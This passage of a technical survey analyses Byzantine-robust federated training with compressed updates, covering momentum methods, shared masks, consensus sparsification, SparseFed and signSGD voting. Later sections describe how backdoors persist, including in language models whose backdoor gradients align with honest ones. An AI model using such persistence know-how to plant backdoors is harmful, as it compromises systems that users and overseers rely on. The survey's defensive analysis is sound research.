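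This algorithm works with minibatches of any size, unlike Byz-EF21. The theorem assumes smooth losses, bounded minibatch noise and heterogeneity bounded by G alone. The final error is at most 18κG², which has the best possible dependence on the share of attackers. If clients compute full gradients and β is 0, the algorithm is identical to Byz-EF21, so the extra √κ in the earlier guarantee came from the proof rather than the algorithm.

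With full gradients, the bound on the number of rounds is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the target gradient length, and it grows with compression. Minibatches add a term that grows as 1/ε⁴ and does not depend on compression. If ε is small enough, this term for minibatch noise makes up most of the bound, and compression adds relatively few rounds to it.

Liu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on a 5% sample of FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters with 62 classes. Clients used Top-k to send a tenth of their coordinates. With the geometric median and nearest-neighbour mixing, accuracy was 80.4% without attackers. When nine of the 20 clients were Byzantine, accuracy was between 77.5% and 78.0% under sign flipping, label flipping and a weak version of Fall of Empires, and 70.8% under A Little Is Enough.

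These are good results for a system where 45% of clients are malicious, but the clients received equal shares of one dataset, which is an easier setting than one where their data differ widely. The algorithm also clearly beat three competing algorithms, including Byz-VR-MARINA, under sign and label flipping. However, the competing algorithms used Rand-k, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of momentum from the benefit of Top-k.

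### RoSDHB

In RoSDHB, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2026, the server applies momentum after it receives the compressed gradients. The name stands for Robust Sparsified Distributed Heavy-Ball, after another name for this kind of momentum. Each round works as follows:

1. The server picks k random coordinates and sends the model and this shared mask, or a seed for it, to all clients.
2. Each client computes its full gradient and sends the k values on the mask.
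3. The server multiplies the values by α and fills the other coordinates with zeros.
4. It uses the result to update the momentum vector it stores for that client.
5. It applies a robust rule to the momentum vectors and updates the model.

A client needs to store only the current model and gradient. It doesn't send positions, because the server already has them.

The shared mask removes one source of spread, since honest messages differ only where the underlying gradients differ. But multiplying the values by α still magnifies those differences, so the expected spread in a single round can be α times the heterogeneity. A lemma in the paper implies that, if the heterogeneity stays constant, momentum reduces this multiple to at most β + (1 − β)α. For α = 10 and β = 0.9, the multiple falls from 10 to at most 1.9.

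Momentum also has to remove noise that all clients share. When every client omits the same coordinates, averaging across clients does not fill them in, and the average message has a squared error of up to (α − 1)‖∇L‖² no matter how many clients take part. Over several rounds, however, the masks cover different coordinates and the errors average out.

### What the RoSDHB bound means

The theorem assumes that the average honest loss is smooth, that the heterogeneity condition with G and B holds, and that κB² is at most 1/7. After T rounds, the expected squared gradient length at a randomly chosen earlier model is at most

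O(α/(T(1 − κB²)) + κG²/(1 − κB²)).

The first term is the error from unfinished training. It shrinks as T grows but is proportional to α, so a client that sends a tenth of its coordinates may need ten times as many rounds. The second term is the error that remains however long training runs. It depends on attackers and heterogeneity, but not on compression.

When B = 0, the bound becomes α/T + κG², so compression slows training without raising the final error, and attackers affect only the final error. RoSDHB can then tolerate any Byzantine share below one half. This is a large improvement over applying a robust rule to independent Rand-k messages, where the earlier condition required the share to stay below 1/(α + 1).

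When B is above zero, the denominator of both terms includes the factor 1 − κB². More attackers raise κ, which further increases a number of rounds that compression has already multiplied by α, so each additional attacker adds more rounds when compression is stronger. At the largest value the theorem allows, κB² = 1/7, the factor 1/(1 − κB²) is 7/6, so attackers add at most about 17% to the first term. With B = 1 and the best possible κ, the requirement that κB² be at most 1/7 allows at most one attacker in nine clients, whereas the general limit for B = 1 is one in three.

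Clients send 1/α as many values per round but may need α times as many rounds, so the bound does not guarantee any saving in total traffic. Compression can still save a lot of traffic in practice, because the bound covers the worst case.

### Comparison with Byz-DASHA-PAGE

For comparison, Gupta and colleagues adapted the Byz-DASHA-PAGE guarantee to full gradients and Rand-k. They chose favourable conditions for it, with no differences in how clients' gradients change, and dropped some terms. The result is

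O((1 + 4(α − 1)(1/√n + √κ))/(T(1 − 2κB²)) + κG²/(1 − 2κB²)).

RoSDHB has the better dependence on κB², but Byz-DASHA-PAGE can have a smaller compression penalty. When B = 0, Byz-DASHA-PAGE has the smaller penalty whenever 1/√n + √κ is below 1/4, which happens in large systems with few attackers. The next table compares the factors that multiply 1/T when clients send a tenth of their coordinates and κ has its best possible value.

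| Clients | Attackers | Byz-DASHA-PAGE | RoSDHB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 30 | 10 |
| 100 | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4.4 | 10 |

These numbers omit the constants hidden by the O notation, which differ greatly. The RoSDHB proof has a constant of 45 × 23,200, or about a million, in its first term, while the corresponding constant for Byz-DASHA-PAGE is 2. With the constants included, the RoSDHB bound is much larger in every row, so the theory alone cannot show which algorithm is faster.

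### Experiments with RoSDHB

Gupta and colleagues compared the two algorithms on MNIST, using a network with about 12,000 parameters, and on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18, which has about 11 million. The slowdown figures given earlier come from the same experiments, with 10 honest clients and the trimmed mean. The honest clients had moderately different data and used Rand-k. There were one to nine attackers on MNIST and one to five on CIFAR-10. Each configuration ran five times, for 250 rounds on MNIST and 300 on CIFAR-10.

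Under the Fall of Empires attack, when clients sent at most a tenth of the coordinates, RoSDHB's final accuracy on MNIST was above 92.5%, compared with about 88.5% for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. On CIFAR-10, RoSDHB exceeded 70%, compared with about 44% for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. The table shows how many rounds each algorithm took to reach a given accuracy when clients sent a tenth of the coordinates on MNIST and half on CIFAR-10.

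| Dataset | Attackers | Target accuracy | RoSDHB | Byz-DASHA-PAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 88% | 32 | 201 |
| MNIST | 3 | 86% | 38 | 168 |
| MNIST | 3 | 88% | 53 | not reached |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 44% | 34 | 211 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 42% | 98 | 248 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 44% | 112 | not reached |

Compression reduced total traffic. To reach 85% accuracy on MNIST with one attacker, a RoSDHB client sent about 125,000 values without compression and 24,000 when it sent a tenth of the coordinates each round. With three attackers, the totals were 215,000 and 40,000. In both cases, sending a twentieth of the coordinates each round roughly doubled the total compared with sending a tenth, because training took many more rounds.

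The gap was wider when clients had very different data. In a test on MNIST with one attacker and a tenth of the coordinates sent, RoSDHB reached 93.7% accuracy in the most heterogeneous setting, while Byz-DASHA-PAGE reached 71.9%. The ranking was the same under the A Little Is Enough attack.

However, not all of this advantage comes from handling compression better. With one attacker and no compression, Byz-DASHA-PAGE needed 19.6 rounds to reach 85% on MNIST, nearly twice as many as RoSDHB. RoSDHB also used a much larger step size on CIFAR-10 after tuning without attackers, 0.7 compared with 0.03 for Byz-DASHA-PAGE.

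The baseline may also have a problem. In Rammal and colleagues' original Byz-DASHA-PAGE, the server aggregates the estimates it has accumulated for each client, but in the pseudocode that Gupta and colleagues print, it aggregates only the latest compressed messages. If Gupta and colleagues' experiments followed that pseudocode, they tested a weaker algorithm than the original.

The CIFAR-10 runs were also short. With minibatches of 128 images, 10 honest clients process 384,000 images in 300 rounds, which is fewer than eight passes through the training set. The results therefore cover early training and not the accuracy of a fully trained model.

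### Limits of the theory

The RoSDHB theorem covers full gradients and a single local step per round. The MNIST tests meet these conditions, but the CIFAR-10 tests use minibatches, which the theorem doesn't cover. Gupta and colleagues leave minibatches and several local steps to future work.

The theorem requires settings that are far from practical. The largest step size the theorem allows shrinks as α grows, and β depends on the step size. At α = 10, 1 − β is at most about 1/19,000, so the momentum would average over many thousands of rounds. The experiments used β = 0.8, which reduces independent noise by a factor of 9.

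Storing a history for each client also relies on the same clients continuing to take part. A phone that returns after a hundred rounds has an outdated momentum vector on the server. An attacker may take over a previously honest client or lose control of a compromised one. If the attacker loses control, the server's estimate for that client still contains malicious values even though the client is now honest.

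### Memory on clients and servers

The algorithms differ in how much history they keep and who keeps it. The table below lists what each one stores, apart from the current model and gradient, which every client needs. The final errors omit constants and apply when B = 0.

| Algorithm | Extra storage on the client | Server storage per client | Client sends | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-VR-MARINA | previous model | none | compressed change, sometimes a full gradient | κG²/p |
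| Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 | previous model | gradient estimate | compressed change, sometimes a full gradient | κG² |
| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | previous gradient, estimate | gradient estimate | compressed change with correction | κG² |
| Byz-EF21 | estimate | gradient estimate | compressed gap between gradient and estimate | (κ + √κ)G² |
| Compressed momentum filtering | momentum, estimate | momentum estimate | compressed gap between momentum and estimate | κG² |
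| RoSDHB | none | momentum | k gradient values | κG² |

For a model with 7 billion 32-bit parameters, each stored vector takes 28 gigabytes. A RoSDHB client stores two vectors (56 gigabytes), while Gupta and colleagues count four for a Byz-DASHA-PAGE client (112 gigabytes).

The server must store much more. For each algorithm, Gupta and colleagues give a total of 2(n + 1)d values, which covers a long-term vector and a current update for each client, plus the model and the aggregate. With 20 clients and 7 billion parameters, that is 2 × 21 × 7 billion = 294 billion values, or about 1.2 terabytes at 32 bits per value. With 100 clients, it is about 5.7 terabytes.

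A RoSDHB server could save almost half of this memory by keeping the current messages compressed. If clients send a tenth of the coordinates, 20 messages take 56 gigabytes instead of 560. But the server still needs a full momentum vector for each client, so compression does not reduce the largest part of its memory use.

### Reducing heterogeneity with redundant computation

The heterogeneity term, κG², remains when compression noise is reduced. Gradient coding reduces heterogeneity by giving the same data to several clients. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) combines gradient coding with compression in the Com-LAD algorithm.

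The server first splits the data into N parts, where N is the number of clients, and gives every client all N parts. Each round, it randomly assigns each client a group of r parts, and these groups overlap. The client computes the gradient on each assigned part, averages the r gradients, compresses the average and sends it to the server. The server then applies a robust aggregation rule.

Before compression, the expected squared distance between such an average and the gradient over all parts is at most (N − r)/(r(N − 1)) times the original heterogeneity. With 100 clients, processing three parts instead of one reduces this bound to about a third, and processing ten reduces it to about an eleventh. If every client processes all 100 parts, the honest clients' averages are identical, but compression noise remains because clients still compress them independently.

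An older method, DRACO, uses enough redundancy to remove the effect of attackers completely. In a test with 20 attackers among 100 clients, DRACO required every client to compute 41 gradients per round. Without compression, the new method performed nearly as well with 20 gradients per client. DRACO does not work with compressed messages.

Li, Allouah and colleagues tested Com-LAD, the compressed version, only on linear regression with 100 parameters. Thirty of the 100 clients flipped and doubled their messages, and each client sent 30 coordinates. With three parts per client, Com-LAD with the trimmed mean and nearest-neighbour mixing had the lowest loss. Without mixing, it did slightly worse than the norm filter of Ghosh and colleagues.

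The method's convergence theorem does not cover this test. With this compressor, even the best possible κ would require each client to process more than 700 parts, and there are only 100. The method is also unsuitable when clients must keep their data private. It suits projects where volunteers train on public data and can accept some repeated work.

### Adding differential privacy

A client's update can reveal information about its training examples even when the data stays on the client. Differential privacy limits this leakage by requiring that changing one training example has only a small effect on the probability of any output. Usually, each client's update is clipped to a maximum length, and the client or server adds Gaussian noise.

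When clients add this noise themselves, it hides malicious updates much as compression noise does. It affects every coordinate, so its squared length grows with the size of the model.

Islamov and colleagues combine robust aggregation with clipping and two layers of momentum in Byz-Clip21-SGD2M. They prove that it converges with high probability if the losses are smooth and very large gradient noise is rare. Earlier methods often required bounded gradients, a condition that even a simple quadratic loss violates, or non-private data on the server. They test the algorithm with small networks on MNIST. The algorithm does not compress updates, so its guarantees do not cover a system with privacy noise, compression noise and attackers at once.

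## Sparse updates and the coordinates the server does not see

The algorithms in the previous section mostly give the server a running estimate of every coordinate for every client. A server without these estimates has only the latest messages, and sparsification removes most of their entries. It needs a rule for interpreting the missing entries, and both obvious rules cause problems.

### When each client picks its own coordinates

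If 20 clients each send a tenth of their coordinates through their own random mask, the server receives two values per coordinate on average. But it receives no value for 12% of coordinates, one for 27% and two for 29%.

The server can set the missing values to zero and take the coordinate-wise median. With 20 values, the median is the midpoint between the tenth and the eleventh, so it differs from zero only if at least ten clients report the coordinate with the same sign. The chance that ten or more clients report a given coordinate is about 7 in a million, so in a model with 7 billion parameters, at most about 50,000 would change in a round, and training would practically stop even without an attacker. The trimmed mean with f = 4 differs from zero only if at least five clients report the coordinate with the same sign, which happens for at most 4% of coordinates.

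None of this violates the robustness guarantee, because independent masks make the spread so large that an output of zero is well within the error that κ allows.

The other option is to combine only the values that clients actually sent. Suppose one of the 20 clients is malicious and sends −100 where honest clients would send about 1:

| Honest reports | Average over reporters | Median over reporters |
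|---|---|---|
| none | −100 | −100 |
| 1.0 | −49.5 | −49.5 |
| 1.0 and 1.2 | −32.6 | 1.0 |

If the server averages the updates, the attacker can set the result to any value in every coordinate it sends. Taking the median limits the attacker only in coordinates that at least two honest clients also send. For 42% of the coordinates the attacker sends, at most one honest client sends a value, so the attacker can still set the result to any value.

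Colluders do better by sending the same coordinates. If four of the 20 clients are malicious and all send the same tenth of the coordinates, they outnumber the honest reporters on 93% of that tenth. Adding clients doesn't help if the malicious share stays the same. With a malicious share a, the colluders supply a·n values for each of their coordinates, and the honest clients supply about (1 − a)n/α. The colluders have the majority once a exceeds 1/(α + 1), or one in 11 when clients send a tenth. The compression-noise bound gave the same limit earlier for B = 0.

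The server can stop colluders from concentrating on the same coordinates by assigning each client's mask itself. With thousands of clients, the honest ones would then be in the majority on nearly every coordinate. But with only 20 clients, four attackers would still, by chance, equal or outnumber the honest reporters on about 19% of all coordinates.

Recommender systems have this problem even without compression, because a client has useful gradients only for items its user has interacted with. In *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary robust rules pull the updates for most items towards zero. They therefore aggregate each item's gradients over only the users who interacted with it, and find that rarely used items become easy to attack. In a dataset from the games platform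 Steam, 97% of items have fewer than 200 interactions. If 5% of clients are malicious, each item can receive up to 197 malicious gradients, enough to outnumber the honest users of most items.

### Why a shared mask helps

If all clients send the same coordinates, the server has a full set of values for each one, and a median or trimmed mean works as intended. Yang, Wang and Li (2023), in *FedREP*, prove a general version of this point. For two sparsified updates, the squared distance is the sum of

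- (vⱼ − wⱼ)² over coordinates that both clients send,
- vⱼ² over coordinates that only the first sends, and
- wⱼ² over coordinates that only the second sends.

Suppose two clients both have the update (5, −3, 1, 1). If one sends the first and third coordinates and the other sends the second and fourth, the server compares (5, 0, 1, 0) with (0, −3, 0, 1). The squared distance is 36, even though the clients' updates are identical. If both clients send the same coordinates, the distance is zero. A coordinate that only one client sends adds its full squared value to the squared distance, instead of a squared difference, so these terms usually dominate when honest clients roughly agree. They are certain to be zero only if the clients always send the same coordinates.

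Real clients disagree somewhat, and a shared mask can't remove that. As in RoSDHB, rescaling the values makes the expected spread α times the heterogeneity: a squared difference grows by α², but each coordinate is in the mask with probability only 1/α. The spread is then at most

αG² + αB²‖∇L‖².

The corresponding bound for independent masks has an extra term, (α − 1)‖∇L‖². For example, suppose the heterogeneity is 0.1‖∇L‖², four of 20 clients are Byzantine, and clients send a tenth of their coordinates. With independent masks, the spread is at most 10‖∇L‖², and the best possible rule guarantees a squared error of at most 3.3‖∇L‖². With a shared mask, these bounds are ‖∇L‖² and 0.33‖∇L‖².

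These errors are measured against the honest average on the mask, which lacks nine tenths of the gradient. RoSDHB uses momentum to fill in the rest over time.

The factor α partly reflects the choice of units. If the server doesn't rescale the values, the expected spread is the heterogeneity divided by α, but the signal's squared length shrinks by the same factor. With or without rescaling, the ratio of spread to signal is on average the same as without compression. A malicious update is therefore no harder to tell from honest ones on the coordinates the mask keeps than it would be in a full update.

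### Consensus sparsification

A random shared mask selects coordinates without regard to their importance. Top-k selects the important ones, but different clients select different sets. Yang, Wang and Li combine the two ideas in a method they call consensus sparsification, in which clients agree on a list of coordinates before sending values.

Secure aggregation is a second reason for clients to agree on which coordinates to send. It is a cryptographic protocol that lets a server learn the sum of several updates without seeing any single one. Clients add random numbers that cancel in the sum, but these numbers would fill in all the zeros of a sparse update. If the clients have agreed on the coordinates, they need to add random numbers only to those coordinates.

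With n clients and a budget of K coordinates, a round of FedREP goes as follows:

1. Each client trains locally and adds the residual it kept from earlier rounds.
2. It lists its K/n largest coordinates and sends the list without the values. For privacy, it can replace some entries with random ones.
3. The server merges the lists, which gives at most K coordinates, and sends the merged list to everyone.
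4. Each client prepares its values on that list and stores the rest as its new residual.
5. The server assigns clients at random to groups of s. Secure aggregation reveals only each group's average.
6. The server applies a robust rule to the group averages and sends the result back on the same coordinates.

Yang and colleagues prove that this never increases the expected distance between two honest updates. Even with the extra exchange of lists, a client in a group of 32 transfers about 97K bits per round, counting both directions, compared with 128K for ordinary Top-k with the same K.

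The merged list also limits sabotage, because a malicious client can nominate useless coordinates but can't remove anyone else's. Seven malicious clients out of 32 can waste at most 22% of the budget. In an older scheme called CLT-k, a single client chooses the coordinates for everyone each round, so a malicious client can waste the whole round when its turn comes.

Grouping reduces robustness because one bad client spoils its group's average. Seven bad clients in groups of two can spoil seven of 16 groups, which is still a minority. In groups of four, they would spoil about five of the eight groups on average, which is too many for any robust rule to work. With n clients in groups of size s, aggregation is safe in the worst case only if the number of bad clients, f, is below n/(2s), so using larger groups for stronger privacy means tolerating fewer attackers.

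The convergence theorem is much weaker than the idea behind it. Its final error includes a term that grows with both the share of attackers and a compression factor H. If clients nominate only their largest coordinates, H is dn/K, which is 640 for n = 32 clients and K = 0.05d. The term remains even if all clients hold the same kind of data. This is because the proof bounds the distance between honest updates by their total lengths, including residuals, and never uses the result that consensus keeps honest updates close.

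Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 32 clients, seven of them Byzantine. They set K to 5% of the coordinates. FedREP performed about as well as the norm filter of Ghosh and colleagues under the sign flipping and Fall of Empires attacks. It performed better under A Little Is Enough, but was unstable under that attack with the trimmed mean.

In a separate comparison with a version that sends every coordinate, FedREP lost almost no accuracy when clients sent about 7.9% of the coordinates on average, and only a little at 1.7%. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, its final accuracy was higher than the full version's. Yang and colleagues suggest that sparsification brought honest clients' updates closer together, but they did not test this explanation.

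In other tests, Byzantine clients nominated their smallest coordinates, random ones, or the same ones as an honest client, and none of these strategies had much effect on accuracy. Adding random entries to the lists for privacy had a larger effect. Accuracy dropped quickly once these entries made up more than about 95% of the lists, possibly because large values stayed in the residuals.

In all these tests, each client received an equal, random share of the data, so the results provide little evidence about settings where honest clients disagree strongly. Yang and colleagues also did not study backdoors. The merged list could help a backdoor, because it always includes the coordinates an attacker nominates.

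### Keeping only the largest coordinates

Panda's group and Zhang's group both started from the empirical observation that a few coordinates account for most of the length of an average honest gradient. A backdoor teaches the model something that honest data does not, so it may need different coordinates. If the server applies only the largest coordinates of the combined update, most of the backdoor should disappear.

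Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, built a defence on this argument. Each round has four steps:

1. Clients send their updates, and any update longer than a limit L is scaled down to length L.
2. The server takes the plain average and adds momentum.
3. It adds the result to a residual that it keeps from earlier rounds.
4. It applies the k largest coordinates of this total to the model and keeps the rest as the new residual.

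Here the server chooses the coordinates after combining the updates. In SparseLoCo, a language model pre-training method covered in a later section, clients apply Top-k themselves, so an attacker can choose which coordinates to send.

Step 1, which clips each client's update to a length of at most L, is essential because it limits how many coordinates malicious clients can push into the top k. Suppose two of 100 clients are malicious and L is 5. Together they can add a vector of length at most 2 × 5/100 = 0.1 to the average. If a coordinate must reach 0.002 to be among the top k, they can push at most (0.1/0.002)² = 2,500 otherwise empty coordinates over that threshold in one round. Without clipping there is no such limit, and in a test on CIFAR-10 without it, the attackers changed the model's answer on every image they targeted.

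The residual in step 4 weakens the argument, because the server postpones small values instead of deleting them. If attackers add 0.001 to a coordinate every round and honest clients don't offset it, the total reaches 0.002 in two rounds. Honest clients' residuals also build up, which raises the threshold, so the server may still postpone the attackers' values for much longer.

The basic version doesn't save upload bandwidth, since clients send full updates and only the server's reply is sparse. A second version uses FetchSGD, in which each client sends a sketch, which is a small table of random signed sums of its coordinates. The server can add these tables and approximately recover the largest coordinates of the total. Panda and colleagues found that this version also resisted attacks.

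### What SparseFed's certificate guarantees

SparseFed comes with a certified radius, a limit on how far attackers can move the final model. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the parameters of the attacked model and those of the model that training would have produced without the attack. The limit is

R = Λ(1 + wc)^Λ · (ρ + 2γ), with w = min(d, 2k).

Λ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds. The constant c limits how much one gradient coordinate can change when the model changes, ρ is the most the attackers can add to the average in a round, and γ is the most that sparsification can change an update. Without sparsification, w = d and γ = 0.

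The proof tracks how a small, early change to the model spreads by altering later gradients, which alter the model again. If the server changes only k coordinates per round, fewer coordinates carry the disturbance forward. For a network with 7 million parameters and k = 1,000, w falls from 7 million to 2,000.

Sparsification makes the limit worse in a single round because it adds 2γ. It helps over many rounds, but by then the limit is usually too large to be useful. Panda and colleagues calculate c = 1/4 for a one-layer network. Their CIFAR-10 runs last 2,400 rounds, with a learning rate that rises to 0.2 and falls again, so Λ is about 240. If c were 1/4 there too, (1 + wc)^Λ would be 501²⁴⁰, a number with more than 600 digits, whereas the measured distance was about 31,000.

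The certificate's use of clipping also has a gap. The certificate defines ρ as a sum of absolute values, but clipping limits the Euclidean length, and the sum can be up to √d times the length. Panda and colleagues nevertheless set ρ to the malicious share times L. For 7 million parameters, the correct value could be about 2,600 times larger.

### How well SparseFed worked

The experiments are more informative than the certificate. For three of the four image datasets, each client held images from a single class, and about two of the 100 clients in each round were malicious. The attackers tried to make the model mislabel 500 chosen test images. On the fourth dataset, FEMNIST, 1,000 of 35,000 clients tried to make the model classify the digit 7 as a 1. All malicious clients in a round sent the same update.

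The table shows how often the attack succeeded. All the defences also used clipping. Bulyan selects updates with repeated rounds of Krum and then applies the trimmed mean. The last column gives ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no attackers; an undefended model scored 90.0% under the same conditions.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
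| Clipping only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | no convergence | 80.8% |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | no convergence | 80.4% |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 79.8% or 87.0% |

Outlier-detection rules work poorly in this setting because honest clients, each with data from only one class, send very different updates, while the colluders send identical ones. Krum selects updates that are close to others, so it favours the colluders. Even without attackers, Krum and the coordinate-wise median did no better than chance on CIFAR-10.

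In their summary, Panda and colleagues write that SparseFed lowers accuracy by at most 1%, but on CIFAR-10 the drop is 10 percentage points with k = 1,000 and 3 points with k = 50,000. The main text gives k = 1,000 as the setting for this network, and the appendix gives 5,000 for most runs. The 4.6% attack rate therefore probably comes with an accuracy loss closer to 10 points than to 1.

Clipping alone also did unusually badly because clients multiplied their updates by the learning rate before clipping, which has little to do with sparsity. Late in training, this made honest updates tiny, while malicious ones could still be as long as the limit allowed. When clients sent plain gradients instead, the attack's success rate against clipping alone fell from 100% to 66%. Its success rate against SparseFed in that test was 5.6%, so SparseFed still added a lot of protection.

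### Backdoors that survived

SparseFed assumes that backdoors and honest training use different coordinates, and that updates to the backdoor's coordinates stay too small for the server to apply. Later tests found exceptions to both assumptions.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, found that backdoors in rarely updated coordinates last longer than ordinary ones because honest clients seldom overwrite them. In one test of next-word prediction on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor worked more than half the time for 17 rounds after the attackers left, while one in rarely updated coordinates did so for 70 rounds. Across their tasks, backdoors in these coordinates typically lasted two to five times as long as ordinary ones.

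In the Reddit test, SparseFed weakened such a backdoor "but not entirely", although a server that applies only the largest coordinates should block it almost completely. The residual may explain this, since it lets small values build up until the server applies them, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

SparseFed was less effective against backdoors whose updates overlapped with honest ones, because Top-k keeps a backdoor that uses the same large coordinates as honest training. In later tests on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a backdoor in rarely updated coordinates succeeded between 22% and 36% of the time under SparseFed. A backdoor whose updates closely resembled honest ones reached a 90% success rate by round 150.

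That second result comes from a weak model. Even without an attack, a comparable model trained with plain averaging classified only about 25% of ordinary images correctly. The result still shows that not all backdoors have the separation SparseFed requires.

These results are all from 2023 or earlier and are hard to compare because the studies used different datasets, attack strengths and measures of success. For this reason, *BackFed* (2025) introduced a common benchmark for federated backdoors in vision and language models.

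### Evidence from language models

For large transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the more recent evidence is indirect. It concerns whether ordinary training removes a backdoor, and the answer depends on how the honest and backdoor gradients line up. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with a first-order approximation. If g is the honest gradient, G is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and η is the step size, one honest step changes the backdoor's loss by about

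−η⟨g, G⟩,

where ⟨g, G⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If this sum is positive, honest training strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, honest training weakens it. The approximation holds only for small steps, and the alignment can change during training.

The same formula shows when Top-k would not help. If the toy update g is (5, −3, 1, 1) and G is (2, 0, 0, 2), the sum is 12. Keeping only the two coordinates of g that are largest in magnitude lowers the sum to 10, so the sparse honest step strengthens the backdoor almost as much as the full one. If G were (0, 0, 2, 2), the sum would fall from 4 to 0. Top-k would then stop honest training from strengthening the backdoor, but it would not remove what the model had already learned.

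Backdoors in real language models can align strongly with honest gradients. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares ordinary backdoors with ones designed for this alignment. After further fine-tuning on programming and mathematics problems, the ordinary backdoors survived less than 30% of the time, and often not at all in larger models. The aligned ones survived 99–100% of the time. Neither language-model study used federated training or sparse updates, so the survival rates don't carry over directly to SparseFed, but they make it unsafe to assume that a backdoor in a transformer will lie in coordinates that honest training doesn't change.

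## One-bit updates and majority voting

Compression has mostly helped attackers so far, because it makes honest messages less alike. Sending only signs also hinders them, because a sign cannot carry a large value. A server that counts signs therefore gives every client an equal vote in every coordinate.

*signSGD* (2018) introduced this method, which works as follows:

1. Each client computes a minibatch gradient and sends the sign of every coordinate.
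2. The server takes the majority sign in each coordinate and sends the result back.
3. Every client moves each parameter by a fixed step η against the majority sign.

Messages in both directions take one bit per coordinate. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each upload is 875 megabytes and takes about six minutes at the 2016 average US upload speed, instead of three hours and twenty minutes. FeedSign, a fine-tuning method covered later, has each client cast only one vote per round.

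If clients send a magnitude along with the signs, as they do with the scaled sign compressor, a malicious client can send an enormous one, so clients must send only the signs. Taking signs only after adding up the updates, as in the training of the language model Templar-1B, limits the size of each step but does not by itself give clients equal votes.

### Limiting influence without detecting the attacker

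In the earlier example, four honest clients send values near 1 and a fifth client sends −100. Under majority voting, the −100 counts as one negative vote and loses four to one. In general, f malicious clients can change the result only where the honest clients' margin is at most f votes. Even then, they move the parameter by only η per round. With η = 0.0001, winning the same vote for 1,000 rounds moves it by 0.1, so attackers who keep winning can still do damage slowly.

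The server limits the attacker's influence this way without learning who the attacker is. Sending only signs removes some of the evidence that could identify the attacker, because every sign vector has the same length, √d, and a filter that discards the longest messages cannot separate them.

### The assumption about gradient noise

Voting works if each honest client is more likely than not to have the right sign. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote Is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, ensure this by assuming that the minibatch noise in each coordinate is symmetric and has a single peak. Let S be the size of the true gradient in a coordinate divided by the standard deviation of its noise. The chance of a wrong sign is then at most

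1/2 − S/(2√3) for S up to 2/√3 ≈ 1.15,

and at most 2/(9S²) for larger S. At S = 0.1, the bound is 47%.

Without the assumption, voting can fail even if all clients are honest and have the same data. In the earlier example of a gradient that is usually −1 but has a positive mean, most signs are wrong, and adding clients makes a wrong majority more likely. Larger minibatches help because averaging over more examples makes the noise more symmetric.

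Bernstein and colleagues checked three randomly chosen parameters of ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10 and found that the gradient noise was nearly symmetric, with one peak. They also found that S had fallen below 1.15 in every coordinate by about the fortieth pass through the data. The signs that honest clients send therefore become less reliable as training goes on.

### The 2018 experiments

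In the best-known test of the method, now mainly of historical interest, Bernstein and colleagues used seven cloud machines to train ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, on the ImageNet photo collection. The machines sent the signs of their momentum. The model still learned when up to three machines reversed their signs, though with three, training became slightly unstable until the experimenters lowered the learning rate.

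A separate test compared voting with Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best, by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven clients. Multi-Krum collapsed when there were more than two attackers, while voting lost accuracy gradually. However, Multi-Krum can be set to tolerate at most two attackers among seven clients, so its collapse was to be expected.

### How many attackers can a vote tolerate?

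Bernstein and colleagues proved that voting tolerates any malicious share below one half, but only for "blind" attackers, who choose how to alter their gradients before seeing them and do not cooperate. Let p be the chance that an honest client has the right sign and a the malicious share. A blind attacker who reverses its own signs is right with probability 1 − p, so the expected share of right votes is

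(1 − a)p + a(1 − p).

This is above one half whenever p is above one half and a is below it.

Colluders can do more harm by working out the true sign together and all sending its opposite. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, identify this as the most damaging attack. Only honest clients now cast right votes, so (1 − a)p must exceed one half, which means

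a < 1 − 1/(2p).

For p = 0.6 the limit is about 17%, and for p = 0.9 it is about 44%. It reaches 50% only if honest clients are always right. Tolerating three attackers among seven clients, as in the ImageNet test, would require p to be above 7/8.

The table applies this to 20 clients with independent errors. The last two columns give the chance that the majority has the right sign, counting ties as failures.

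| Chance an honest sign is right | Limit on malicious share | All 20 honest | 4 of 20 send the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 7% | 56% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 76% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 99% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 44% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Adding clients helps only below the limit. Above it, a larger vote is more reliably wrong.

Clients can raise p by using larger minibatches, since S grows with the square root of the minibatch size. If the noise is Gaussian, going from p = 0.6 to p = 0.9 takes minibatches about 26 times larger. Mengoli and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a small network on MNIST with 27 clients. With minibatches of 64 images, training failed once more than 33% of clients were malicious. With 512, it succeeded even when 48% of clients were malicious. But 512 images is almost a quarter of each client's data, and they ran each setting only once.

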